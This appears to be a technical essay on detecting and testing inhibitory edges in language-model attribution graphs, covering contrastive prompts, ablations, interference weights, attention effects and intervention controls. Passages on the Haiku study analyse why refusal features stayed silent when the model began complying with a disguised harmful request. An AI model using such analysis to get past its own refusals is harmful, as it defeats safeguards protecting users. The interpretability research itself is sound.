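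The results therefore show that a classifier can detect many errors without a separate measure of inhibition, but not whether such a measure would help. Removing the whole group of statistics that includes the edge weights lowered the AUROC on arithmetic from 0.925 to 0.909, so edges as summarised here contributed little. Retraining the classifier with each graph's positive and negative edge-weight totals added would be an easy way to test whether measuring inhibition separately helps.

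Signs would also help diagnose the errors. In one case, Llama multiplied before it had finished an addition inside brackets, and setting a single multiplication feature to zero corrected the step. That feature may have received too much excitation or too little inhibition, and the intervention does not show which. The researchers fixed another error by turning up a feature that was less active than it should have been, which could likewise have been due to too little excitation or too much inhibition.

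### The case for positive-only figures

The best argument for leaving out negative edges is that it keeps the figure readable. In DifFRACT, the median pruned graph for an image-stream feature still has 310 nodes and over 16,000 edges. An author has to omit nearly all of those edges, whatever their sign, and keeping the ones that support the output is a reasonable rule if the figure is meant to show what supports it.

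Positive edges can also be enough to find a good intervention. To correct the red stop sign and two similar errors, Mazur and colleagues turned down the red feature and three text features that excite it. FLUX then drew the requested colour in between 26 and 30 of the 30 images for each prompt. A positive-only graph would have contained all three text features. In a larger comparison, intervening on features from the graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images, against 76.7% for features chosen because they are often active alongside the red feature. This difference in colour accuracy was not statistically significant, but intervening on the graph's features destroyed the object less often (13.8% against 21.7%).

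Another argument is that some negative edges may come from the transcoder and have no counterpart in the model. Suppose a transcoder has one feature for dogs and one for poodles, and each adds 2 to the input of a later animal feature. When the text mentions a poodle, both activate and add 4. If the real MLP adds only 2, training may produce a third feature that subtracts the extra 2. The graph would then have an inhibitory edge that only corrects the transcoder's double counting.

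This is plausible, but the same reasoning applies to positive edges, so doubts about the transcoder are a reason to check edges of either sign. In the poodle example, one of the two +2 edges is as artificial as the −2 edge. Deleting only the negative edge leaves the animal feature with an apparent input of 4, twice the correct value.

A figure that shows only positive edges is acceptable if its caption states that negative edges are omitted and gives their total at each important node. For the feature at the start of this section, "+6 shown, −4 not shown" would be enough to warn readers that the feature is much closer to its threshold than the figure suggests.

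## Finding inhibition that the graph leaves out

An attribution graph has nodes only for active features, so when inhibition silences a feature completely, the graph shows neither the feature nor the inhibition. The newer graphs that Mazur and colleagues build for image models also include only features with an activation above zero. Tools for interpreting attribution graphs start from the same nodes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a way to group a graph's features into supernodes, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label the nodes that remain after pruning. Neither method looks for features that the graph omits.

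Researchers can add a silent feature to a graph by hand, but choosing which one is hard because Haiku's largest transcoder has 30 million features, and all but a few hundred are silent at any given token. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search by comparing pairs of prompts. They also proposed removing active features to see which silent ones become active, but did not report trying it.

### Comparing two prompts

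The comparison takes five steps.

1. Write two prompts that differ in one respect, so that the behaviour of interest appears on prompt A and is missing on prompt B.
2. Run both and record which features are active at the token that matters, usually the last one.
3. List the features that are active on A and silent, or much weaker, on B.
4. Add these features as targets to the graph for B and run a backward pass from each one's encoder.
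5. For each target, add up the positive and the negative edges separately, and check whether the positive ones alone would exceed the threshold.

The Batkin and Jordan prompts are the standard example of such a pair. The method takes little compute, because step 3 leaves a few hundred candidates at most and the compute needed for a graph grows in proportion to the number of targets. Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so a 20-token prompt already has about 4,700, and another 235 would add about 5% to the compute.

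A silent feature's incoming edges are as well defined as an active feature's, because they add up to the feature's input before the threshold applies. Its outgoing edges are all zero because its activation is zero, so its influence is also zero, and pruning will delete the node unless the user exempts it. To see what the feature would have done, a user can multiply its outgoing weights by the activation it would have had without the inhibition.

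Step 5 matters because a feature can be silent on prompt B for lack of excitation, even without inhibition. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1. On prompt A, the conversation format contributes +3 and a feature for unfamiliar names contributes +2, for a total of 5. On prompt B, the format still contributes +3, but the unfamiliar-name feature contributes nothing and a feature for a familiar name contributes −4, for a total of −1. Lost excitation accounts for 2 of the 6-point drop and inhibition for 4. Without the −4, the input would be 3, which is above the threshold, so the feature is suppressed. If the format had contributed only 0.8 on both prompts, the drop and the −4 edge would be the same size, but the feature would be silent on B even without the inhibition, because 0.8 is below the threshold.

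Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, raise a similar objection to methods that explain image classifiers by swapping part of one picture for part of another. The swap both removes and adds something, so either could cause a change in the output. Their example is a network that recognises an Irish setter partly because the snouts of other breeds are absent. Tracing "Irish setter" back on a picture of a setter can't reveal this, since the other snouts aren't in the picture. Hesse and colleagues therefore trace "Irish setter" back on pictures of other dogs, where those snouts make negative contributions.

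Step 4 does the same with a language model's features, keeping the target and switching to an input where the inhibitor is present. Hesse and colleagues use many inputs instead of a single pair, which would be a sensible extension here. Tracing what feeds into the target on a hundred varied prompts would show which sources repeatedly have negative edges to it, including sources absent from the original pair. Hesse and colleagues warn that attribution is noisy and that a negative contribution does not by itself prove inhibition.

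Another option is to find a prompt on which the inhibition is incomplete. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) proposes studying vision models with images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. A prompt that did both to the target feature would leave it weakened but active, so the negative edge would appear in an ordinary graph. In the Haiku study, the question about Andrej Karpathy's papers came close to being such a prompt.

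The main weakness of contrastive pairs is that the analyst has to guess which behaviour was suppressed on prompt B in order to write prompt A. A wrong guess gives a list of irrelevant features. Ameisen and colleagues regard the need to guess as a loss, because much of the appeal of attribution graphs is that researchers can explore them without deciding in advance what to look for. The method also misses features that are suppressed on both prompts. Using several versions of prompt A and keeping the features that recur makes the list less dependent on the wording of one prompt, but doesn't solve either problem.

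### Silent features that nothing inhibited

A baseline prompt helped in the Haiku study when the model began to comply with a disguised harmful request. The graphs traced the first words of the reply to copying and grammar, but did not show why the "harmful request" features had stayed inactive or nearly inactive.

The researchers used the plain version of the request as a baseline to list the features that should have been active, then looked up each one's activation on the disguised prompt. Besides the two that were weakly active, they found two at only about 2% of their baseline levels. The baseline graph also showed that features combining the dangerous topic with the act of asking for it normally excite these features. On the disguised prompt, those upstream features were missing at the point where Haiku could first have refused.

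The researchers concluded from the comparison that the refusal pathway lacked excitation, and they tested this by turning up one of the missing features. Their explanation involves no inhibitor, so an analyst who assumed that every silent feature is suppressed would probably have searched for one without success. Adding up each silent feature's positive inputs, as in step 5, would check this directly, because if the total is below the threshold, inhibition was not the cause.

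### Removing active features one at a time

As an alternative, Ameisen and colleagues propose looking for silent features that are "one ablation away" from being active. The user ablates each active feature in turn by setting its activation to zero, reruns the model, and records which silent features become active. This doesn't require a second prompt or a guess about what was suppressed.

With attention frozen, and counting only direct effects, a simple condition predicts the result. Let $h_t$ be the input to a silent feature $t$ and $\theta_t$ its threshold. Removing a source $s$ switches the feature on if

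$$h_t - A_{s \to t} > \theta_t$$

The target silenced by a hidden edge of −1.8 in the earlier example meets this condition, so removing the source would reveal it.

The search takes one run per active feature, or about 4,700 runs for a 20-token prompt on Haiku, which is a lot of compute but feasible. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts to check whether influence scores predict the effects on later features. Someone repeating that experiment could also record which inactive features switch on.

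Redundancy is a more serious problem than compute. Suppose a target with a threshold of 1 receives +3 from its excitatory sources and −3 from each of two inhibitors, for a total input of −3. Removing either inhibitor raises the input only to 0, so the target stays inactive. Removing both would give it an activation of 3, but testing every pair of 4,700 features would take about 11 million runs.

Redundant inhibition may be common. In the Haiku circuit, several groups of features inhibit the "can't answer" features by more than one route, and even large changes to one whole group did not restore the ordinary apology. Removing a single feature would probably have revealed nothing. Removing one supernode at a time is a reasonable compromise, although the analyst then has to choose the groups, which reintroduces some guesswork.

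Not every feature that switches on after an ablation was directly inhibited by the removed source. Models can compensate for damage, and Ameisen and colleagues note that inactive components may become active and dampen the effect of an ablation, so the feature could be a backup. Computing the edge from the source to the feature can rule out direct inhibition, which requires a negative edge.

The hits also need ranking, because some silent features would switch on but barely change the output. Multiplying each feature's restored activation by its effect on the difference between two logits would put the important ones first.

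### Reading the weights instead

The problem comes from studying one prompt at a time, so one alternative is to read the transcoder's weights directly. Ameisen and colleagues call the prompt-independent part of the weight between two features a virtual weight, written $V_{ij}$ for source $i$ and target $j$. A strongly negative virtual weight is visible even if the target is never active.

Unfortunately, many large virtual weights arise by chance between features that have nothing to do with each other. Researchers call these interference weights. To filter them out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. The result is the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

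$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\, a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the source and the target, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighting each token by the target's activation.

TWERA removes the inhibition we want to find. If a source with a weight of −4 silences its target whenever it is active, the product $a_j a_i$ is zero on every token, so the score is 0. If a source with a weight of only +0.5 has an activation of 3 whenever the target is active, the fraction is 3 and the score is 1.5.

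An inhibitor that sometimes fails to silence its target gets a nonzero score, but only because of those failures. Suppose the inhibitor with the weight of −4 has an activation of 2 on 100 tokens where the target would otherwise be active. It silences the target on 98 of them, and on the other two the target has an activation of 2. On 900 further tokens the inhibitor is inactive and the target has an activation of 5. The fraction is (2 × 2 × 2) / (2 × 2 + 900 × 5), or about 0.0018, and multiplying it by the weight gives a score of about −0.007. If the inhibitor had silenced the target on all 100 tokens, the score would have been zero.

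Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA handles inhibition badly. The Haiku study mapped harmful-request features by following TWERA weights upstream, so its map could show which specific harms excite the general feature but would have missed anything that reliably inhibits it.

TWERA also gives high scores to many extremely small virtual weights, which Ameisen and colleagues found happens because the two features are so often active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that the ranking therefore depends on the dataset used to count joint activity. Newer scores can also multiply by joint activity. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits a model's weight matrices into components instead of using transcoder features. It scores a pair of components by multiplying how much they participate on the same data by how well the direction one writes matches the direction the other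 reads. If one component drops out whenever another is present, the pair would score zero, however strongly their directions oppose each other.

Joint activity alone can't supply the sign of a connection either. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compares two maps of the features in models of cell biology, one built from measured causal effects and the other from statistics of joint activity. Between 91% and 95% of the target features were the same in both. The causal map also included the direction, size and sign of each effect, and the paper reports that inhibition dominated.

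### Interference or inhibition

Going back to raw weights would restore the −4, along with all the interference that TWERA was meant to remove. It would also restore the large negative weights between features that are never active together, which may be interference or real inhibition.

A toy model gives some idea of how these weights could arise. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) train small networks to pass features through a layer with fewer dimensions than features. One version has two sets of 100 features, and each input activates two features, both from the same set. The weights between the sets vary more than the weights within them, and some are very large and negative.

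A likely reason is that such weights don't hurt the network's performance. When a feature from one set is active, every feature in the other set should be zero, and outputs cannot go below zero, so pushing them further down has no effect. Some of these weights may also be useful, because they cancel stray positive input that would otherwise activate a feature from the wrong set. Even in a network this simple, it is hard to tell which weights are useful and which arose by chance. Olah and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

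We can tell them apart by working out what the target's activation would be without the weight. In the invented cases below, every target has a threshold of 1, and the last column shows how much the source changes the target's activation.

| Case | Weight | Source's activation | Target's other input | TWERA | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real inhibition | −4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Interference | −4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
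| Excitation | +0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | +1.5 |

The source silences the target in the top row and makes no difference in the middle row, where the target would be inactive anyway. Neither the weight nor TWERA distinguishes these two cases.

### A score that includes silenced targets

The closest thing to an automated search for silencing comes from Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They point out that the usual linear score gives zero to any weight whose target is off. Their replacement recomputes the target without the weight and passes the result through the threshold:

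$$\Delta_{s \to t} = a_t - \text{JumpReLU}(h_t - A_{s \to t})$$

This gives the last column of the table. On a single prompt, $\Delta$ is non-zero for a silent target exactly when removing that one edge would switch the target on, so the formula also automates the one-ablation test for direct effects.

Turner and colleagues then estimate how much the change affects the output. They multiply $\Delta^2$ by the variance of the feature's effects on the logits, weighted by the model's probabilities, and average half the product over about 537 million tokens. A feature that raised every logit equally would score zero, because it wouldn't change the output probabilities. The calculation can skip every token where the source is inactive, which reduces the compute needed.

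One example is a feature that is strongly active on line breaks in blocks of repeated code declarations. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention with nearly the opposite effect. The two effects together supply at most about 30% of what the feature needs to activate. The weights alone therefore wrongly suggest that the feature tracks how far into a document the model is.

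Sorting by the new score brings negative weights from other whitespace tokens to the top. When there is code nearby, line breaks and other whitespace tokens get similar amounts of excitation through attention. The negative weights mean that the feature needs much more excitation to activate on the other whitespace tokens, so inhibition keeps it off there. An ordinary attribution graph for one of those tokens would have no node for the feature.

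The evidence comes from a one-layer model with only 2.9 million parameters, and even this model has 331 million virtual weights. Because all of its transcoder features are in the same layer, none can inhibit another, and every inhibitor in the study is a token or a position. The method also removes one weight at a time, so it would miss redundant inhibitors, as single ablations do. Turner and colleagues say that these measures do not scale well to frontier models.

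Turner and colleagues' score also still undercounts inhibition that has made a token unlikely. For weights into outputs, they use a linear estimate that contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. Suppose a feature lowers a token's logit by 5, leaving it with a probability of 0.1%. The estimated effect is ½ × 25 × 0.001, or about 0.012. The exact change in the model's probabilities is about 0.13, ten times as much, because without the feature the token's probability would be 13%. This may be why, when they pruned each family of weights separately, their score clearly beat raw weight size for every family except negative weights from features to outputs.

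### Inhibition through attention

When applied to an ordinary attribution graph, all of these methods hold attention patterns fixed, so they miss inhibition that works by changing attention. One feature can inhibit another by preventing a head from attending to a token that would have activated the second feature. Entity features in Google's Gemma models disrupt attention in roughly this way.

Suppose an attention head can attend to a name or one other token. It gives each a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The other token scores 0. The name scores 3 because of a match with the current token, so it gets 95% of the attention. If a different feature then subtracts 5 from the name's score, the score falls to −2 and the name gets 12%. If the name would contribute 4 to some later feature at full attention, the edge shrinks from 3.8 to 0.48.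 The graph shows a small positive edge from the name but doesn't show that another feature reduced it. If the later feature has an activation threshold of 1, it may stay inactive, and then even that edge would disappear.

A real example comes from the Haiku study, in the reply where Haiku complied at first and then broke off after one sentence. Features for the start of a new sentence seemed to help trigger the refusal. Setting them to zero with attention frozen mostly made Haiku refuse more directly. When attention could respond to the same change, Haiku went on complying. The features' important effect evidently ran through attention, so the graph could not show it.

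Anthropic published a method for tracing such effects in July 2025. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that a head's score is a product of two residual streams. One belongs to the token doing the looking, called the query, and the other to the token it might look at, called the key. If each stream is a sum of features, the score expands into one term for every pair:

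$$\text{score} = x_q^{T} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, b_j \left(v_i^{T} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features on the query and key tokens, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the directions those features write, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's query-key (QK) matrix. Each term is a QK attribution. A positive term raises the score and a negative one lowers it, so the −5 in the example would appear as a term for the two features responsible.

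Kamath and colleagues also connect attention to the edges of the graph by computing how much of each edge every head carried, which they call head loadings. This is impractical with transcoders, because an edge can pass through a chain of heads in successive layers and the number of possible chains grows exponentially. They therefore use sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild the residual stream at each layer from a small number of features, and trace edges only between neighbouring layers. However, this makes the effects that pass through MLPs nonlinear. A negative edge in one of these graphs may therefore hold only near the exact activations on that prompt, and its size is not comparable with that of an edge in a transcoder graph.

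The clearest inhibitory result concerns how Haiku checks a statement. When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", it outputs "Yes", and when the colour is red it outputs "No". Tracing back from "Yes" leads to a feature for plausible properties, and tracing back from "No" leads to one for discordant statements. Each feature is active only on its own prompt. Both get strong input from features on the word "banana", but those inputs don't explain why each prompt activates one feature and not the other.

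The difference lies in which heads carry the information. Kamath and colleagues found separate sets of "concordance heads" and "discordance heads". Pairing yellow with banana raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, while pairing red with banana does the reverse. On the yellow prompt, the yellow features therefore help keep the discordance heads from attending to "banana", and the discordant-statements feature stays inactive. A frozen-attention graph would omit both this inactive feature and the route by which it is inhibited.

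To test this, the researchers changed only the heads' query-side input on the yellow prompt, turning a yellow feature down and a red one up. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads seem to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The experiment supports the circuit as a whole but does not isolate the negative term, because the two changes affected both sets of heads at once. The discordance heads' extra attention could be due to the added red as much as to the missing yellow.

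A feature can also reduce attention to a token by raising another token's score. In the two-token example, a feature that raised the other token's score from 0 to 4 would cut the name's share of attention from 95% to 27% without contributing a negative term. An analyst therefore has to compare the scores at every position the head could have attended to. Kamath and colleagues have the terms for all positions, but say that they still find the important inhibitory effects by manual inspection. This is another form of the problem from the start of this section, since an analyst has to suspect that a head should have attended to a position before checking why it didn't.

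Once an analyst has found a suspicious term, its effect is easy to calculate. Turner and colleagues derive what happens to an attention weight $\alpha$ after removing a contribution $c$ from the score:

$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha\, e^{-c}}{1 - \alpha\,(1 - e^{-c})}$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.12 and $c$ = −5, this gives 0.95, the name's share before the inhibition. The head's output changes only if the tokens carry different information, so shifting its attention between tokens with the same content has no effect downstream, however large the negative term.

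The number of terms is a practical obstacle. If 200 features are active on each of two tokens, there are 40,000 feature pairs to check for a single head on those tokens alone. Heads also compensate for one another. In an example where Haiku repeats a name from earlier in the text, Kamath and colleagues had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads to alter the output. When they froze the other heads, they had to change fewer than half as many. A feature that stops one head from attending may therefore have little effect on what the model does, because a later head retrieves the same information.

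*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces the number of terms by training the model further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. On ten pruned graphs for GPT-2, explaining 90% of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. The simpler circuits belong to the retrained model, and the original may work differently. The count also covers only heads that carried information along an edge. When a feature stops a head from attending, that head carries almost nothing, so sparser attention makes it no easier to find.

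## Testing an inhibitory edge by intervention

An inhibitory edge describes the local replacement model, which may work differently from the language model it stands in for. To test the edge, a researcher changes the source feature's activation inside the real model and measures what happens to the target, to later features and to the output. A thorough check consists of six tests, in this order:

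| Test | Expected if the edge is right | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Turn the source up where the target is active | the target's activation falls | it stays level or rises |
| 2. Turn the source down to zero where the target is silent | the target becomes active, if its other inputs exceed its threshold | it stays silent even though they do |
| 3. Check later features and the output | features that the target excites follow it up or down | the target changes but nothing after it does |
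| 4. Vary the strength | the effect grows steadily from small changes onwards | nothing happens until the change is extreme |
| 5. Repeat with attention frozen and free | the effect appears with attention frozen | it appears only with attention free |
| 6. Compare with random features, matched in number and layer | the source has a much larger effect | random features do the same |

### Constrained and iterative patching

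The real model has no unit for a transcoder feature, so a researcher turns a feature up or down by changing the MLP outputs. To multiply the feature's activation $a_s$ by $M$, the researcher adds $(M-1)\,a_s$ times the feature's decoder to the MLP output at each layer the feature writes to.

Adding these changes one layer at a time while the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a CLT feature adds 1 at layer 2, and the MLP at layer 3 responds by adding 0.5. The transcoder has learned to predict this response, so the feature's decoder for layer 3 also adds 0.5. If the researcher adds both of the feature's changes, the MLP still responds to the first one, and the total added at layer 3 is 1.0 instead of 0.5.

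Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers.
3. At each layer in the range, add the feature's change to the recorded MLP output, and use the result whatever the earlier changes would have done to that MLP.
4. Run the model onwards from the last layer in the range, letting the later MLPs respond normally.

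The MLPs inside the range can't respond, so each change counts once, but this also blocks any effect that has to pass through them. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act mostly through other features at layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect on the output to level off as the range approached layer 13, then shrink as the range covered more of those layers. If a range covers the layers where a target acts, a missing effect on the output is not evidence against the edge.

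Iterative patching recalculates the features inside the range, so they can respond to the change and affect one another. It captures the effects that constrained patching blocks, but errors can accumulate because the calculation passes through the transcoder repeatedly. Those effects are also the replacement model's predictions, so they can't establish whether the language model behaves the same way. Constrained patching is better for checking edges.

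### Why a direct edge almost always passes

Suppose the range extends up to the target's layer, with attention and normalisation frozen. Every MLP between the source and the target is then fixed, and the only part of the target's input that can change is the source's direct contribution:

$$\Delta h_t = (M-1)\,a_s\,w_{s \to t} = (M-1)\,A_{s \to t}$$

The change in the target's input is the edge weight multiplied by a constant. For an edge of −0.6, tripling the source's activation lowers the target's input by 1.2, regardless of how the real MLPs would have responded. The experiment can therefore reveal a bug in the software but not a mistake in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that steering experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct edges when attention is frozen, and are certain to confirm them when the intervention extends to the target's layer.

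Ending the range several layers before the target makes the first test harder, because the real MLPs in between can then respond and might cancel the source's effect. The predicted change should include only what the source writes within the range.

The more important test is whether the predicted effects downstream of the target occur. Suppose the graph shows that a source inhibits a target, the target excites a later feature, and that feature raises a token's logit. Strengthening the source is nearly guaranteed to lower the target's activation, but the later feature and the logit will drop only if the real MLPs respond as the transcoder predicts.

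The choice of layer range can also exaggerate an effect. In their acronym experiments, Ameisen and colleagues tried several end layers for each supernode and used the one that lowered the output's logit most. This is a reasonable way to find where a feature acts, but any control should go through the same search, because the largest of many measurements tends to be large even for an irrelevant feature.

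### When the target stays silent

Turning down an inhibitor may fail to activate its target even if the edge is correct. In the invented cases below, the target's threshold is 1, and the last four columns give its input at different settings of the source.

| Case | Other inputs | Edge | Source unchanged | Source halved | Source at zero | Source at −2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source alone suppresses the target | +2.5 | −4 | −1.5 | 0.5 | **2.5** | **10.5** |
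| Another inhibitor is active too | +3 and −3 | −3 | −3 | −1.5 | 0 | **6** |
| The target has too little excitation | +0.4 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −0.35 | 0.4 | **3.4** |

Bold marks the settings at which the target is active. In the first case, halving the source raises the target's input by 2, but the input stays below the threshold. A researcher who recorded only activations would see no effect, so the target's input is worth recording too. This is partly why Mazur and colleagues trace a feature's input instead of its activation.

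The second case is the redundant inhibition described in the previous section, where the researcher has to turn down both inhibitors. In the third case, the target lacks excitation, so it isn't a suppressed feature on this prompt.

A setting of −2× activates the target in all three cases, because a large enough negative multiple will activate any target with a negative edge. If $E$ is the sum of the target's other inputs and $\theta$ its threshold, the target becomes active when the source's multiple falls below

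$$M^{*} = \frac{E - \theta}{|A_{s \to t}|}$$

For the three cases this gives about 0.38, −0.33 and −0.4. A positive value means removing the source is enough to activate the target, while a negative value means the researcher has to add excitation that the prompt did not supply. An experiment that starts at −10× can't distinguish between these two situations, so the second test should start at 0×.

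### Checking later features and the output

A target can change without affecting the output if it plays no part in producing that output on the prompt. A May 2026 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread notes that two features can be active on the same prompt but feed entirely different later features, so that only one affects the answer. Looking at a feature's strongest downstream connections modestly improved a language model's predictions of which features would have a steering effect. It therefore makes sense to check the target's outgoing edges before intervening and write down which features and tokens should change.

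Predicting the specific answer an intervention will produce is more informative than predicting only that the answer will change. On the prompt "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues turned down the features for the final digit 6, and Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 is what adding 9 to itself would give. By the same logic, turning down the features for 9 should have produced a final digit of 2, from 6 plus 6, but Haiku answered 91. The pathway for the final digit clearly matters, but this simple account of how it works is incomplete. Checking only whether 95 disappeared would have missed this, because it disappeared in both experiments.

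Their ablations of every feature in 20 graphs, mentioned in the previous section, measured how well graphs predict effects in general. Each ablation used constrained patching from the ablated feature's layer to two layers above it. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean that both rank the pairs in the same order. Few pairs had a large estimated influence but no measured effect, or a large measured effect but little estimated influence.

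This is good evidence that influence identifies which features affect each other, but it doesn't test whether the graph gets the sign of each effect right. Influence is unsigned, so the researchers took the absolute value of each measured effect. If the graph showed strong inhibition and the experiment found equally strong excitation, the pair would count as agreement. They also divided each effect by the target's original activation, so the correlation excludes features that inhibition had completely silenced, because their original activation is zero. Part of the correlation may also come from direct edges that constrained patching was almost bound to confirm.

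A signed version of the experiment would compare each path's predicted sign with the direction of the measured change. It should report negative effects separately. If 90% of the effects in a sample were positive, a method that predicted a positive sign for every effect would get 90% of the signs right and miss every negative effect.

The other validation is the comparison from the first section. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the language model, with attention frozen in both, and the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. For the largest transcoder of the 18-layer model, the similarity ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8 depending on the layer. Agreement declined over further layers, much more in the sizes of the effects than in their directions. The researchers suspect that the missing normalisation step in the replacement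 model explains much of the difference in size.

Cosine similarity can be high even when one predicted effect has the wrong sign. Suppose the replacement model predicts a change of +4 in one direction and −1 in another, and the real changes are +4 and +1. The cosine similarity is 15/17, or about 0.88, although the effect in the second direction was excitation, not the predicted inhibition. The 0.8 figure therefore can't replace a test of the edge itself.

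### Choosing the strength

Setting a feature to zero often has little effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues, like the researchers in the Haiku study, often had to use negative multiples of a feature's activation or values well above its typical level. Both groups suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

Their paper suggests several reasons this could happen. Constrained patching applies only the part of a feature's output that falls within the chosen range. Several similar features often share one role, and an analyst may have found only some of them. Supernodes also differ in size and in the strength of their edges. For example, setting the single "say A" feature to −1× barely affected the acronym, but setting it to −5× did. The transcoder also fails to reproduce part of the MLP output, and that part can still support the original behaviour.

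A rough calculation gives an idea of how much might be missing. If a group of features supplies a fraction $f$ of an effect, and the rest stays constant, cancelling the whole effect requires a multiple of

$$M = 1 - \frac{1}{f}$$

A group that supplies half the effect needs −1×, one that supplies 10% needs −9×, and one that supplies 5% needs −19×. By this estimate, the −20× that Lindsey and colleagues used on the known-answer features would fit a group responsible for about 5% of the inhibition. The estimate is only a guide because it assumes that effects add linearly and that the output changes only after complete cancellation.

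A large change to a feature can also affect a target it has no edge to. The model rescales the residual stream before each component reads it, so adding a very large vector shrinks everything else in the stream. Suppose a target with a threshold of 1 receives an input of 1.8, and turning an unrelated feature up to 20× doubles the overall size of the stream. The target's input falls to 0.9, below its threshold, and it becomes inactive. The target looks inhibited by that feature, but any large enough change to the stream could have had the same effect.

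This is why the fourth test covers a range of strengths. Suppose a target with a threshold of 1 has other inputs of 2.7 and an edge of −0.6. Doubling the source should lower the target's activation from 2.1 to 1.5, and tripling it should silence the target by lowering its input to 0.9, which is below the threshold. A steady decline at these modest strengths supports the edge. If the target doesn't respond at 2× or 3× but disappears at 20× along with many unrelated features, disruption is the more likely explanation.

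Experiments on a small model show how much the strength of an intervention can matter. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, a revision of the November 2025 paper on probe prompting, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tried to replace one answer with another in Gemma 2 (2B). On a prompt about the capital of the state containing a given city, they set the features for that city, its state and its capital to −2×, added the corresponding features for another state at 20×, and checked whether the model named that state's capital.

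The default of 20× was often too strong. When the researchers searched for a better setting, successful swaps clustered around 2.4× and 6.9×. In one group of 42 swaps to Oklahoma that had failed at 20×, 37 succeeded at 5×. Raising the setting to 50×, 100× or 200× produced no new successes on 80 near misses. Their method adds decoder vectors to the residual stream at later layers, which may count some effects twice, so these multiples are not directly comparable with those for constrained patching. Starting low and increasing gradually is still sensible with either method.

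### Freezing and freeing attention

An experiment that tests an edge as the graph defines it keeps attention patterns fixed, as the graph does. Repeating the experiment while allowing attention patterns to change shows whether the edge matters when the whole model can respond to the intervention.

If the target's activation falls and the later effects appear both with attention frozen and with attention free, the edge has passed the harder test. If this happens only with attention frozen, the edge may be real, but changes in attention compensate for it, so it doesn't explain the model's behaviour. If it happens only with attention free, the source probably works by changing which positions the attention heads attend to. That may still be inhibition, but the edge is the wrong explanation, and tracing the heads' query-key scores would be a better way to study it.

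Birardi and Paulo left attention free in their swaps. They argue that this makes a successful swap stronger evidence than it would be with attention frozen, where some direct effects are forced. But failures are harder to interpret. They think some swaps failed because the features were chosen from frozen-attention graphs. Running the swaps with attention frozen as well would have helped to identify which ones.

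### Comparing with random features

For each swap, Birardi and Paulo also made three random sets of features. Each had the same number of features in each layer as the labelled set and contained none of the features grouped under the relevant concepts. The table shows how often each kind of set, at the default strength, removed the original answer and how often it produced the intended one.

| Question | Swaps | Original answer removed: labelled / random | Intended answer produced: labelled / random |
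|---|---|---|---|
| State capital | 2,450 | 92.8% / 83.4% | 31.4% / 4.6% |
| Author of a book | 90 | 64.4% / 88.1% | 6.7% / 0% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 64.4% / 87.4% | 23.5% / 0.5% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 37.8% / 74.4% | 4.4% / 0% |

Random features removed the original answer in 74% to 88% of cases, and did so more often than the labelled features for three of the four questions. But they almost never produced the intended answer. (The 4.6% for state capitals may be too high. The paper also reports 0.7% for the best of the three random sets after a search over strengths, and the best of three can't succeed less often than the average one under the same scoring.)

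Birardi and Paulo explain the difference by saying that removing an answer only requires disrupting the circuit behind it, whereas producing a particular answer requires features that represent that answer. This seems right, but their random sets also included features turned up to 20×, so the experiment doesn't separate the damage caused by turning features down from the damage caused by adding others at high strength.

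The labelled features succeeded much more often when the researchers chose the best of seven combinations for each swap and also searched over strengths, reaching 72.8% for state capitals and 77.8% for authors. The random sets had only three attempts per swap, so the default results in the table are a fairer comparison. There, the labelled features still did better for every question, though only slightly for painters.

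This matters for inhibition because turning up an inhibitor is expected to make an answer disappear. If a model stops apologising when a researcher turns up a group of features, that alone doesn't show that the group inhibits the apology, because random features might have the same effect. In swaps involving state capitals, the original answer disappeared about 1.1 times as often with the labelled features as with random ones, so its disappearance was almost no evidence that the features were the right ones. For authors the ratio was about 0.7, so disappearance was slightly more typical of random features. These ratios may not apply to other experiments, but they show why a disappearing answer needs a control.

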